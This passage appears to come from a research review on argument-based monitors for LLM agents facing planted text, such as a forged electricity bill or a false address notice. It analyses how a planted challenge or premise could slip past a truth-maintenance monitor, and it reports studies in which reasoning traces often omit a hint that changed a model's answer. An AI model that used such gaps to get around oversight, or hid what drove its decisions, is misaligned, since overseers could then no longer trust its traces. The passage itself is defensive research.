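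A filter that screens a page before the agent reads it can classify an attack only from its text, while a monitor that runs during the task can also use the agent's trace. Researchers testing attacks could report both classifications, which would show how often a text works as its author intended. They would need several runs with and without the planted text, because a model's reasoning varies even without an attack.

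### Whether independent people agree

The best evidence on whether people can tell rebuttals from undercutters comes from research on ordinary argumentative writing. Peldszus and Stede gave 26 students a five-minute introduction, about half an hour with written guidelines, and 23 German texts of five segments each. The students marked the role of every segment, including whether it rebutted a statement or undercut the link between two statements. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

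$$\kappa = \frac{A_O - A_E}{1 - A_E},$$

where $A_O$ is the observed agreement and $A_E$ the agreement expected by chance. With nine labels, these were 0.56 and 0.20, so $\kappa$ was 0.45, well below the usual standard for reliable labels.

Much of the disagreement involved undercutters. When one student labelled a segment as an undercutter by the imagined opponent, another student agreed only 15% of the time and called it a rebuttal 47% of the time. The students used this undercutter label for about 6% of segments, so their agreement was better than chance, but not by much. Peldszus and Stede think perfect agreement is unlikely, because the distinction between undercutters and rebuttals often depends on how a reader interprets the text. Even the six most reliable students, whose overall $\kappa$ was 0.74, often confused the two.

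*Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts* (Peldszus, 2014) reports much better agreement among three experts, who reached $\kappa = 0.83$ on the complete set of labels for the same texts. But two of the three had written the guidelines, and the texts were constructed to cover the categories.

A larger collection, which also includes texts by ordinary writers, contains 108 rebuttals and 63 undercutters in 112 texts (Peldszus and Stede, 2016, *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*). One expert labelled all the texts and colleagues checked the labels, so the collection provides no independent measure of agreement between annotators.

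Writers in the collection usually present an objection as a rebuttal and then answer it with an undercutter. Peldszus's counts for an earlier version of the collection imply that someone who knew only which side each segment supported could correctly label 153 of the 178 attacking segments, or 86%. Planted text would lack this cue because it always opposes the agent's conclusion, so anyone sorting it would have to rely on its content.

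Language models agree moderately well with people on how to classify replies. Gajewska and colleagues had a human expert and two models sort replies to personal attacks in US presidential debates into rebuttals, undercutters and counterattacks on character. Agreement with the expert was $\kappa = 0.62$ for GPT-5.1 and 0.63 for Grok 4.1. Only 9% of the human debaters' replies were undercutters, so a model could agree fairly well with the expert overall and still be poor at recognising them.

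In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used models to turn short texts into argument graphs. Two people then rated how well the graphs handled undercutters, and gave identical ratings 88% of the time. This figure overstates how reliable the distinction is, because only eight of the arguments contained an undercutter and the raters were judging finished graphs, which is easier than labelling a text from scratch. The graphs also varied considerably when the models processed the same text again, so a class assigned from a single graph may change on another run.

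The studies also draw the boundaries differently. Pirozelli and colleagues give "The lawn isn't wet at all" as an example of a rebuttal to the argument that the lawn is wet, so it rained, but in ASPIC+ this reply would undermine a premise. Gajewska and colleagues deliberately merge premise attacks with rebuttals. Johnson calls the reply about penguins an undercutter, but he words it as an argument that Tweety does not fly, which makes it a rebutter by Pollock's definition.

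None of these studies asked people to sort planted text into all three kinds. Two questions might make that task easier, both asked as if the planted text were true. The first is whether the agent still has its original evidence. If it doesn't, that indicates a premise attack. If it does, the second question is whether the agent also has a new reason for the opposite conclusion, which indicates a rebutting attack if the answer is yes and an undercutting attack if it is no. Attacks that add a rule or target a source would still need separate labels.

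### Whether the class predicts the defence

The argumentation scheme predicts which defences work against which attacks. Checking facts and origins should work against false premises, and ranking sources should work against rebuttals. Neither should stop an undercutter that is true. Stopping one requires checking whether the caveat is relevant to the conclusion.

The experiments loosely fit this pattern. A reliable second source corrected false premises, training models to rank instructions by source made them more robust, and most of the successful one-relation attacks passed a check against the source text. But these results come from different models, tasks and measures of success, so something other than the class of attack could explain the differences.

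A simpler scheme might explain them just as well by classifying planted text only by whether it is false and whether it contradicts other information the agent has. Fact checking depends on the first property and a search for contradictions depends on the second, and both properties vary within a class. For example, invented news of a company's new chief executive is a false premise, but an attacker can write it to contradict many known facts or few. The argumentation scheme adds something only where the difference between rebutting and undercutting matters, as it does for ranking sources and checking relevance.

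AgentLure comes closest to comparing attack types on the same items, because Weng and colleagues ran each of its 40 tasks under all eight injection types. When they removed parts of the ARGUS defence one at a time, condition and skill injection were always among the types that benefited most. Condition injection is a premise attack and skill injection adds a rule, so this is slight evidence against the idea that different classes need different defences. However, each of the four people who built the benchmark wrote two of the types, so apparent differences between types may be due to who wrote them.

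None of the attack experiments described so far tests premise, rebutting and undercutting attacks on the same items. For such a test, one writer could produce all three attacks and a neutral sentence for each item, matched in length and apparent source. The agent could answer that it cannot tell. The study would then try a fact check, a source ranking and a relevance check separately on each text. The classes would be useful to a defender if the best defence differed by class even among texts that were all true. If one defence were best throughout, the simpler scheme would be enough.

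Such a study would need more than 40 items. Five successes in 40 attempts (12.5%) are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 26%, and estimating a rate near 12.5% to within five percentage points would take about 170 items. The study should also include genuine corrections of all three kinds.

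## Recovering and evaluating the argument in a written trace

An argument-based check on an agent can fail at three points. The software may misread the reasoning trace when it turns the prose into an argument graph. The trace may leave out whatever led the model to its answer. Even with a correct graph and a complete trace, the evaluator may misjudge which arguments to accept. Researchers have measured all three problems, though mostly on maths, exam questions and debates in which no attacker had planted text.

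### From prose to a graph

Reasoning models backtrack, check themselves and try out assumptions, which writers of essays and news articles rarely do on the page. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, therefore designed a labelling scheme specifically for reasoning traces. It divides a trace into nodes, usually of one sentence each, and gives each node a role, such as planning, fact, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. Text from the user, retrieved documents and tools counts as context. Fourteen kinds of link connect earlier nodes to later ones, and four of them matter most for checking an argument:

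| Link | What the later node does |
|---|---|
| Infer | Follows from the earlier node |
| Verify | Starts a check of the earlier node |
| Support | Reaches the same statement independently |
| Attack | Contradicts or corrects the earlier node |

The scheme has no separate label for undercutting. If an agent wrote "but the supplier may have changed its address", an annotator could plausibly treat it as a doubtful reflection, the start of a check or an attack relation.

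ReasoningFlow's links only run forwards, so its graph has no cycles. Two arguments that rebut each other form a cycle, but ReasoningFlow keeps only the later argument's contradiction of the earlier one. A program that read these links as defeats would always treat the later argument as the winner. The scheme also cannot show a web page defeating a step that the agent writes after reading it, unless the agent repeats the page's claim after that step. A monitor would have to add these missing relations itself.

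Four of the researchers tested the scheme on 31 traces about maths, physics and chemistry, with two people labelling each trace. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.885 for roles and 0.919 for links (Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common standard). Students labelling short argumentative texts reached only 0.45. But the researchers had designed the scheme, and they started from traces that one of them had already divided into nodes. It is also clearer what follows from what in a calculation than in an argumentative text. The overall figure doesn't measure agreement on attack relations alone.

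Software did less well. The best models had F1 scores of 0.865 on roles and 0.646 on links. F1 combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of true labels that the software finds, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand instead of labelling them from scratch, the score for links was 0.869, but people who edit a plausible graph may leave some of its mistakes in place.

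Software that misses one relation in an argument can reach the opposite verdict. The electricity-bill argument with the planted remark about the abandoned address has six support links and one undercutting relation. If software recovered each of the seven independently with probability 0.9, it would recover the whole graph only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the time. If it missed just the undercutting relation, it would judge the payment justified instead of overruled.

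Even an imperfect graph can help separate errors that lead to a wrong answer from those that don't. Lee and colleagues used models to label 1,260 traces and judge the steps. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. A monitor that flagged every faulty step would mostly report errors that did not lead to a wrong answer. Steps that the reasoning models themselves commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they commented on negatively.

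### Finding undercutters and checking the graph

Few researchers have tested software that specifically looks for undercutters. Pirozelli and colleagues first ask a model which statements support or oppose each conclusion. For each opposing statement, they then give the model the inferences that involve the conclusion and ask whether the statement targets one of those instead. The method's handling of undercutters received an average rating of 2.90 out of 3, but on only eight arguments. The order of the questions is also a security weakness. The model may not identify a neutrally worded caveat, like those in the one-relation attack, as opposing anything, in which case it is never asked whether the caveat targets an inference.

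The same system did badly on standard labelled datasets when it had to find the statements as well as the relations. Its F1 for detecting links between statements was 0.21 on medical abstracts and 0.004 on student essays. The scoring required an exact match of text boundaries, so small differences counted as failures. When the researchers supplied the correct statements, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.23. A large part of the difficulty is therefore dividing the text into statements, which ReasoningFlow's annotators did not have to do independently.

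Developers usually have another language model check the finished graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared such a reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an ordinary program. They took the 112 texts that Peldszus and Stede had labelled and introduced one structural fault at a time, such as a missing field, a reference to a statement that did not exist or a circle of statements that supported one another. The model caught 96% to 100% of each kind of fault in at least one of three runs, while the program catches all of them by design.

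The model wrongly objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests in 6.2% of cases. It objected to 13.8% of graphs with undercutters and 5.6% of those without, partly because it sometimes mistook an undercutter, which blocks an argument, for a statement that supports it. With only 11 objections, the difference could be due to chance.

A well-formed graph may still leave out an undercutter, and no exact check can establish that a graph matches its text. Bąba and Chudziak propose a partial remedy, which they did not test. A program would compute the grounded extension and flag any graph whose main claim is defeated or undecided. For an agent's trace, a flag could mean that the extraction went wrong or that the agent acted on a defeated argument.

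### Checking form and checking calculations

Some methods assess a trace without computing which arguments stand. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, measure how a trace is built, not whether it is true. (A record format for agents' actions shares the name.) Their classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels. Six are the parts of an argument in Toulmin's model, including data, claim, warrant and rebuttal, and the other two cover a model's comments on its own thinking. The score is

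$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C.$$

$V$ measures how closely each sentence's labels match combinations that Kim and Yang consider sound. $C$ measures how well each sentence follows the one before it. A move from data to a claim counts as good, and a move from self-monitoring to a qualification counts as bad.

Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. Part of this correlation may reflect benchmark difficulty, since easy questions tend to produce both tidy reasoning and right answers. Models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in accuracy. On problems from the AIME maths competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.582 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.581, but their accuracies were 32% and 92%.

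The score's correlation with accuracy on ordinary questions does not show that it measures resistance to attack. Suppose a tampered tool returns a bill for 184 euros and the agent concludes that 184 euros is due. The trace moves from data to a claim, which raises the score. An agent that questioned the figure and hedged its conclusion would be responding correctly but would tend to score lower. The classifier was also least accurate on warrants, which undercutters target, with an F1 of 0.547 against human labels.

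*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) also checks some of the content. One model reads only the user's prompt and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. It never sees the trace, so it cannot invent assumptions to make the trace look right. A second model rewrites the trace as a series of steps and lists the statements each step depends on.

An ordinary program then checks that each step relies only on earlier statements, that calculations give the stated results, that the steps obey any constraint a computer can evaluate, and that the conclusion meets the stated goal. A language model checks the rest, such as constraints in everyday language and inferences that rely on common sense. If a step fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries to correct the step. This process improved accuracy on competition maths, robot planning and puzzles about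 family relationships.

These checks test whether a trace is consistent with the problem it started from, so an altered bill would probably pass. VeryTrace treats the facts in the prompt as indisputable, so a developer who put a web page in the prompt would in effect make its claims axioms. The inference from a matching address to a genuine bill is neither a calculation nor an instance of the strict patterns in the system's library, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", so it would go into a catch-all category that a model audits. Protection against undercutting would then depend on that model's judgment.

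### What traces leave out

Even a perfect graph of a trace represents only what the model wrote. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors together guided the decision.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the trace acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

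*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates also depend on the counting method. Three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and on one kind of hint two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance.

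A hint resembles a planted answer, so these results are directly relevant to attacks. With Seed-1.6-Flash, a monitor that read only the trace would have found no acknowledgement of the hint in about 60% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, however well it judged arguments. A monitor that also read the input would have seen the hint, but in those cases it could not have told from the trace that the hint had changed the answer.

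It also matters which text the monitor can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking a model produces before it answers with the answer itself, using 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

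A monitor that read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The count is based on keywords, so a mention of the hint in the thinking does not necessarily mean the model admitted that the hint had any effect. That may be one reason the rates for thinking look so much better than those in the 2025 study.

Traces can mislead without any hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also reports traces that left out important parts of a decision.

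The written trace matters more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to get the answer, but that models may keep writing long after they have settled on one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and links the trace's causal role to the difficulty of the task. If the trace has less effect on easy tasks, an attack on an easy inference could change the answer without leaving much evidence in the trace.

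*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems whose reasoning a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace but still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. An invalid trace therefore does not show that the answer is wrong, or that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

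The links between steps raise the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with a measure of causal influence: how much the probabilities of a later step's words change when an earlier step is hidden from the model. This measure predicted the graph's links little better than connecting each step to its nearest neighbours did. So a graph based on the wording may show which reasons the model gave for a step without showing what made it write the step.

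A monitor can check the argument in a trace even if the trace is unfaithful. If a known fact defeats the only argument given for a payment, the trace does not justify the payment, whatever caused the agent to propose it. A sound argument does not rule out an attack, however, because an agent influenced by planted text may write a sound argument for the attacker's choice.

### Models judging arguments by themselves

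Even if the graph is correct and the trace complete, someone still has to work out which arguments stand. Deveci and colleagues tested how well language models do this with ArgGYM, a benchmark of 1,440 items across twelve tasks, all built on ASPIC+. In six tasks, the model analyzes arguments, for example by giving the status of each claim or predicting what changes after an update. In the other six, it alters a set of arguments so that a particular claim stands or falls. Software works out or checks the correct results, and a second, independently written program gave the same statuses for every set of arguments.

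An answer succeeds only if every part of it is right. Among 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate at 82.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 45.0%. The test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 88.1% on the simplest third of the configurations to 76.5% on the most complex third.

In defeat diagnosis, the task closest to a monitor's job, the model has to find where the support for a claim fails and which arguments are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash got the whole answer right only 57.5% of the time, though it averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. A monitor that gets most of an answer right could still miss the one defeater that should have stopped an action.

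Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with rewards based on the software's verdicts, and tested it on new items:

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six that alter the arguments | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six that analyse them | 16.4% | 26.6% |

The trained model solved about nine in ten tasks that required it to overturn an accepted claim, but it remained poor at explaining why a claim had failed. This kind of training might therefore help someone who designs attacks more than someone who monitors for them. On a separate test in everyday language, the model almost never withdrew a conclusion when new evidence warranted it, either before or after training.

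ArgGYM's items are mostly written in symbols, with every rule and preference stated. A model reading a trace would also have to extract the rules and preferences from prose, so its extraction errors would add to these errors of judgment.

### Passing the graph to a symbolic engine

A program can compute the grounded extension exactly, so a developer could use the language model only to build the graph. Han and colleagues describe two earlier systems that divide the work this way. In LLM-ASPIC+, published by Fang and colleagues in 2025, a model extracts rules and preferences, an ASPIC+ program resolves the conflicts, and the grounded extension guides a final model's answer. An attacker who gets a false preference into the extracted set could make the program reach the wrong result without any error in its logic. For example, the planted preference might be that a newer notice overrides older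 records.

ArgLLMs, published the same year by Freedman and colleagues, use degrees of strength instead. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A program then combines them. If $\beta$ is the claim's starting strength, it first computes

$$g = \prod_{\text{against}} (1 - v) - \prod_{\text{for}} (1 - v),$$

where $v$ is the strength of each argument. If $g$ is positive, the claim's final strength is $\beta + (1-\beta)g$, and if $g$ is negative, it is $\beta + \beta g$. The system accepts the claim if the result is at least 0.5.

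For example, suppose a claim has a starting strength of 0.5, with one argument for it of strength 0.8 and one against it of strength 0.6. Then $g = 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and the final strength is 0.6, so the system accepts the claim. If an attacker adds a second argument against the claim, also with strength 0.6, $g$ falls to $0.16 - 0.2 = -0.04$ and the final strength to 0.48, so the system rejects the claim. The verdict changes even if the new argument only rewords the existing argument against the claim.

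In a November 2026 study, Han and colleagues compared such methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. They also built Qnt-Arg, which takes its arguments from the perspectives of the actual speakers and the starting strength from a specialised decision model that scores a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| How the answer was reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, with two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
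| A language model read Qnt-Arg's arguments | 73.9% |
| A language model answered directly | 74.4% |
| A language model read Qnt-Arg's whole graph | 75.1% |
| The decision model answered directly | 77.0% |
| A program computed the answer from Qnt-Arg's graph | 78.4% |

The program did 3.3 percentage points better than a language model given the same graph and strengths. This is the study's clearest evidence for using a symbolic engine to do the evaluation. But a formal calculation does not make up for poor inputs, since ArgLLM also used a program and did almost ten points worse than direct answering.

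Much of Qnt-Arg's advantage came from its starting strength, which is the decision model's score. When Han and colleagues replaced that score with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.7%, about the same as asking a language model directly. On questions where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

Qnt-Arg also rates each argument and, separately, its relation to the point it supports or opposes. A low rating for the relation can represent an undercutter, because the argument may be true but have little bearing on that point. Merging the two ratings lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, which is weak evidence that judging relevance separately helps.

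Most of the questions are about which side won a debate or what people decided, such as which side changed more of an audience's minds. A system can predict these outcomes well without correctly judging which arguments stand, so these numbers are limited evidence about justified defeat.

In the fact-checking half of the study, the grounded extension often had no effect. With ten retrieved items per question, it included all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. The program can remove evidence only when a model has first found a contradiction.

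### Debate with labelled challenges

In most debates between models, challengers write free text, and nobody records which part of the argument each challenge targets. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, require challengers to label each challenge as undermining, rebutting or undercutting, and to name a more specific strategy, such as offering a counterexample or pointing out circular reasoning.

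Each debater must also set out its claims as premises, one inference and a conclusion, and list what each claim depends on. No claim may be stronger than its weakest dependency. This structure gives an undercutting challenge an explicit target, which an ordinary trace often lacks. The defender can refute the challenge, concede it or defer. A separate adjudicator model then scores both sides, and a successful challenge forces the defender to weaken its position.

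The labels make the record easier to inspect but do not affect the verdict. In ASPIC+, an undercutter succeeds regardless of preferences, while here an attack of any of the three types needs a sufficient lead in the adjudicator's scores. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the undermining strategies include objecting to a position's moral implications, which challenges a consequence rather than a premise.

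The adjudicator's settings had a large effect. In debates about whether free will exists, ten per setting, an agent arguing as an empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic. When it scored only ethics, an agent arguing from religious faith did better with similar arguments. Anyone designing an adjudicator for an agent's payments would need to choose carefully what counts as a good reason, and an attacker might try to write arguments that fit those criteria.

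Giovannelli and Kent chose topics without agreed answers, so they could not measure accuracy, and they did not compare debates with and without the labels. The same model, o4-mini, did all the arguing and judging, so it could have missed the same undercutter in both roles.

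## Monitors that track what a conclusion rests on

An argument graph drawn from a finished trace shows the reasoning at one moment, but a long-running agent also has to withdraw conclusions when something they depend on no longer holds. The agent that saved "the bill is genuine" without its evidence could not do this, because nothing linked the saved conclusion to the matching address. Truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, avoid the problem by recording the justification for each belief. Two monitors from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models.

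### A map of claims and their supports

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model, called the Interpreter, translates each utterance in a conversation into one or more of eight operations. The program, called the engine, applies these operations to a map of claims.

| Operation | Main effect on the map |
|---|---|
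| Observe | Adds a claim with no supports and marks it active |
| Hypothesise | Adds a claim, lists the records it rests on and marks it active |
| Support | Adds a record to an existing claim's supports |
| Undermine | Adds an attack relation and marks an active claim weakened |
| Revise | Marks a claim abandoned |
| Resolve | Marks an unchallenged claim resolved |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
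| Question | Adds an open question |

"Undermine" is broader here than in ASPIC+ and covers any new evidence that makes a claim less plausible. The map also has no entries for inference rules, so the Interpreter would have to record an undercutter as a challenge to a claim, unless someone had written the warrant into the map as an assumption.

A claim is in good standing if it is active or resolved. To check a new statement, the engine starts from the record of its claim, $c$, and follows the links down through everything beneath it. If $\text{Dep}^*(c)$ is the set of records it can reach, including $c$, and $S$ is the set of records in good standing, the statement passes exactly when

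$$\text{Dep}^*(c) \subseteq S.$$

A statement with no record fails the check. The check doesn't need to call a language model, and its running time grows at most linearly with the size of the map.

### A retraction worked by hand

The electricity bill example gives a small map. To show what survives a retraction, we add last month's bill, $e_3$, and the conclusion $q$ that this month's bill is higher.

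| Record | Rests directly on |
|---|---|
| $e_1$: a bill for 84 euros is in the mailbox | Nothing |
| $e_2$: the sender's address matches the contract | Nothing |
| $e_3$: last month's bill was for 60 euros | Nothing |
| $u$: the user asked the agent to pay | Nothing |
| $g$: the bill is genuine | $e_1, e_2$ |
| $d$: the money is due | $g$ |
| $p$: the agent should pay | $d, u$ |
| $q$: the bill is higher than last month's | $e_1, e_3$ |

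Suppose the agent rereads the contract and finds that the addresses differ after all. A Revise operation marks $e_2$ abandoned. The engine can then search the links in reverse to find every conclusion that depends on $e_2$:

$$\{g\} \;\rightarrow\; \{g, d\} \;\rightarrow\; \{g, d, p\}.$$

Another round adds nothing, so the search stops. The engine reports these three conclusions but does not change their labels. If the agent now proposes to pay, the check goes from $p$ to $d$ to $g$ to $e_2$ and fails there. The comparison with last month's bill still passes.

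The search has to continue past the first link. He and colleagues tested this on 64 cases with known dependencies, drawn from medical and financial case files. A search that stopped after one link found the whole affected set in 13 cases, and the full search found it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain, and 61 when it read the entire outline of the case. In this test, the engine's advantage over GPT-4o was mainly its speed and its guarantee of finding the whole affected set, which holds only if the recorded links are correct.

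### Results on revised beliefs and updated facts

ReviseQA tests belief revision. A model judges a conclusion again after each of seven edits to the facts, across 930 scenarios. A second test, part of MemoryAgentBench, gives the model a stream of 455 to 18,332 numbered facts, of which later facts replace 35% to 40%, and asks for current values. Some of its questions need one fact and others need several linked facts. These are the results for the weakest and strongest of the five models tested, with the engine receiving updates in structured form:

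| Model and what it read | First two edits all correct | All seven edits correct | One current fact | Linked current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full text | 12.7% | 0.8% | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieved text | 35.6% | 14.9% | 46.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records from the map | 54.4% | 20.2% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, full text | 47.6% | 16.1% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, retrieved text | 50.8% | 24.2% | 95.0% | 13.0% |
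| GPT-4o, records from the map | 62.8% | 34.8% | 97.8% | 73.8% |

(GPT-4o read the full text only for the shortest stream of facts.)

In a control with GPT-4o-mini on updated facts, ordinary retrieval answered 70.8% of the one-fact questions correctly. Removing outdated facts first raised this to 98.0%, so tracking which facts were still current explains the whole gain on these questions. On linked facts, the same change raised accuracy only from 6.5% to 22.8%. When the system also selected records by following links from the names in the question, accuracy reached 71.5%, so most of the gain on linked facts came from better selection.

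The benefit was much smaller on long everyday conversations. The map raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 out of 1 on questions where some of the evidence was revised later in the conversation, but made no significant difference when all the evidence still stood.

Switching from structured updates to raw text had little effect on accuracy in the two main tests. With GPT-4o as the Interpreter, accuracy on ReviseQA changed by at most 2.26 percentage points after two edits and 1.94 after seven. On the fact streams, accuracy with three smaller models changed by at most 1.5 points, though this result covers only the two shorter streams. The Interpreter recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that affected a ReviseQA conclusion.

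These texts consist of explicit edits or short numbered facts, so changes are easy to recognise. He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. With the most helpful prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact set of operations in 63% of turns and GPT-4o in 52%. On the four turns where a claim's standing or the group's awareness changed, the figures were 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50% for GPT-4o. An agent's trace is probably closer to this conversation than to a list of numbered facts.

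Every update in ReviseQA and the fact streams is also legitimate. In the streams, the newer fact always replaces the older one, so a monitor that accepted whatever it read last would do well. These results therefore don't measure how monitors handle planted updates.

### What happens if a planted challenge reaches the record

For their security guarantee, He and colleagues assume that the adversary may choose the statement under test but cannot alter the map or the conversation record that the Interpreter reads. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who corrupts the model's context or memory but not the monitor's record. For example, if a false memory makes the agent announce that the user approved a payment, but the recorded conversation contains no approval, the announcement fails the check.

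The condition does not hold for an agent whose monitor also records the contents of web pages and emails. He et al. did not test that case, but its consequences can be worked out from their update rules.

A planted premise would enter as an observation. The rule for Observe requires a sincere assertion, but the engine cannot check sincerity. If a tampered tool returned a bill for 184 euros, the engine would mark that amount active, and a payment of 184 euros would pass.

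A planted challenge could remove a correct claim. The rule for Undermine requires only that the new evidence make the claim less plausible, even very slightly, and the Interpreter has to judge this when it chooses the operation. The engine then marks the claim weakened without comparing the challenge with the claim's supports or checking who made it. Every challenge, including a rebuttal that a trust ordering would have defeated, therefore works like an undercutter in ASPIC+, which no preference ordering can stop.

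The rules also contain no operation that restores a weakened claim. Suppose a web page falsely reports that the supplier gave up its email address, and the Interpreter records this as a challenge to $g$. The agent then finds a contract record showing that the address is still in use.

| Stage | Payment in ASPIC+ with the trust ordering | Payment under the engine's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the bill and the matching address | Justified | Passes |
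| The planted report arrives | Overruled | Fails, because $g$ is weakened |
| The contract record refutes the report | Justified again | Still fails |
| The agent infers $g$, $d$ and $p$ again as new records | Justified | Passes |

The old $d$ and $p$ still point to the weakened $g$, so the agent has to rebuild the whole chain. The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples, where a team sets aside the idea of writing its own software because six weeks is too short. If the deadline later moved, the objection would lose its support, but the idea would remain weakened until somebody proposed it again.

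This would be fairly easy to change. The engine already stores the attack relations, and He and colleagues assume that they form no cycles. A program can compute the grounded extension of such a graph in time proportional to the graph's size, so the engine could reinstate a claim as soon as its challenger was defeated. The change would not help while a planted challenge went unanswered.

Another weakness is that the engine rejects a claim if any record supporting it is unreliable. Suppose a tracking entry and a warehouse log both indicate that a shipment has arrived. If the log turns out to be unreliable, the tracking entry is usually still reason enough to believe the shipment arrived, but the engine would reject the claim. Each additional record supporting a true conclusion therefore gives an attacker something else to challenge.

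The map does record who made each claim, and a developer could use this to limit which sources may weaken which claims. He and colleagues applied a narrow rule like this to the everyday conversations, preventing the assistant's statements from retiring a commitment the user had made. Extending the rule to web pages would protect $g$ from the planted report, but it would also block true warnings.

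### Withdrawing the assumed links

Grounded Continuation checks whether a claim's recorded supports still stand, but its final check does not test whether they were ever sufficient. In the Generative Montage attack, for example, the reports behind the claim that a police officer was the first victim were true, and nobody had retracted them. The claim would therefore pass if the map listed those reports as its supports.

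To detect such conclusions, Hu and colleagues first measured how far each post moved a model's belief when the model read it alone. The effects varied more within misleading feeds than within ordinary news. But they varied nearly as much or more in artificial narratives whose posts did establish the conclusion. A threshold set to flag 10% of short lists of facts flagged 81% to 100% of these sound narratives, depending on the model. A post's influence on the reader therefore does not show whether it supports the conclusion well.

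The Grounded Monitor instead classifies each post by what it would establish if it were accurate, using GPT-4.1-mini to assign one of four labels. If the claim is that an airport has closed, an official closure notice *grounds* it. A report of stranded passengers is *abductive*, meaning that it makes the claim plausible but leaves the reader to infer it. Other posts may *undermine* the claim or be *irrelevant* to it. The monitor removes all support that rests on an abductive link and checks whether any remains. In the version tested, this means checking whether at least one post grounds the claim.

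The monitor also measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim. With $n$ posts, of which $n_g$ ground the claim, $n_a$ are abductive and $n_u$ undermine it, it computes

$$\text{salience} = \frac{n_g + n_a - n_u}{\lceil n/2 \rceil},$$

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The alarm goes off if salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. If five of seven posts are abductive and two are irrelevant, the formula gives 5/4, which becomes 1, so the alarm goes off. A single grounding post would prevent it.

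The alarm went off for 91.1% of 158 misleading feeds and 4.4% of 158 ordinary feeds about the same events. This was an easy comparison, because the ordinary feeds barely promoted the claims. The harder comparison used 80 feeds that the researchers built in the same persuasive way around true claims. The monitor found a grounding post in only 38.8% of these, compared with 6.3% of the misleading feeds. Since both groups had an average salience of about 0.9, the alarm probably also went off for most of the true-claim feeds where the monitor found no grounding post.

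### How much the warnings helped

Hu and colleagues then gave four small models the monitor's warning whenever the alarm went off, and allowed them to answer "uncertain". An answer counted as correct if it accepted a true claim, or if it was "false" or "uncertain" in response to a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the feeds used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and regenerated the feeds.

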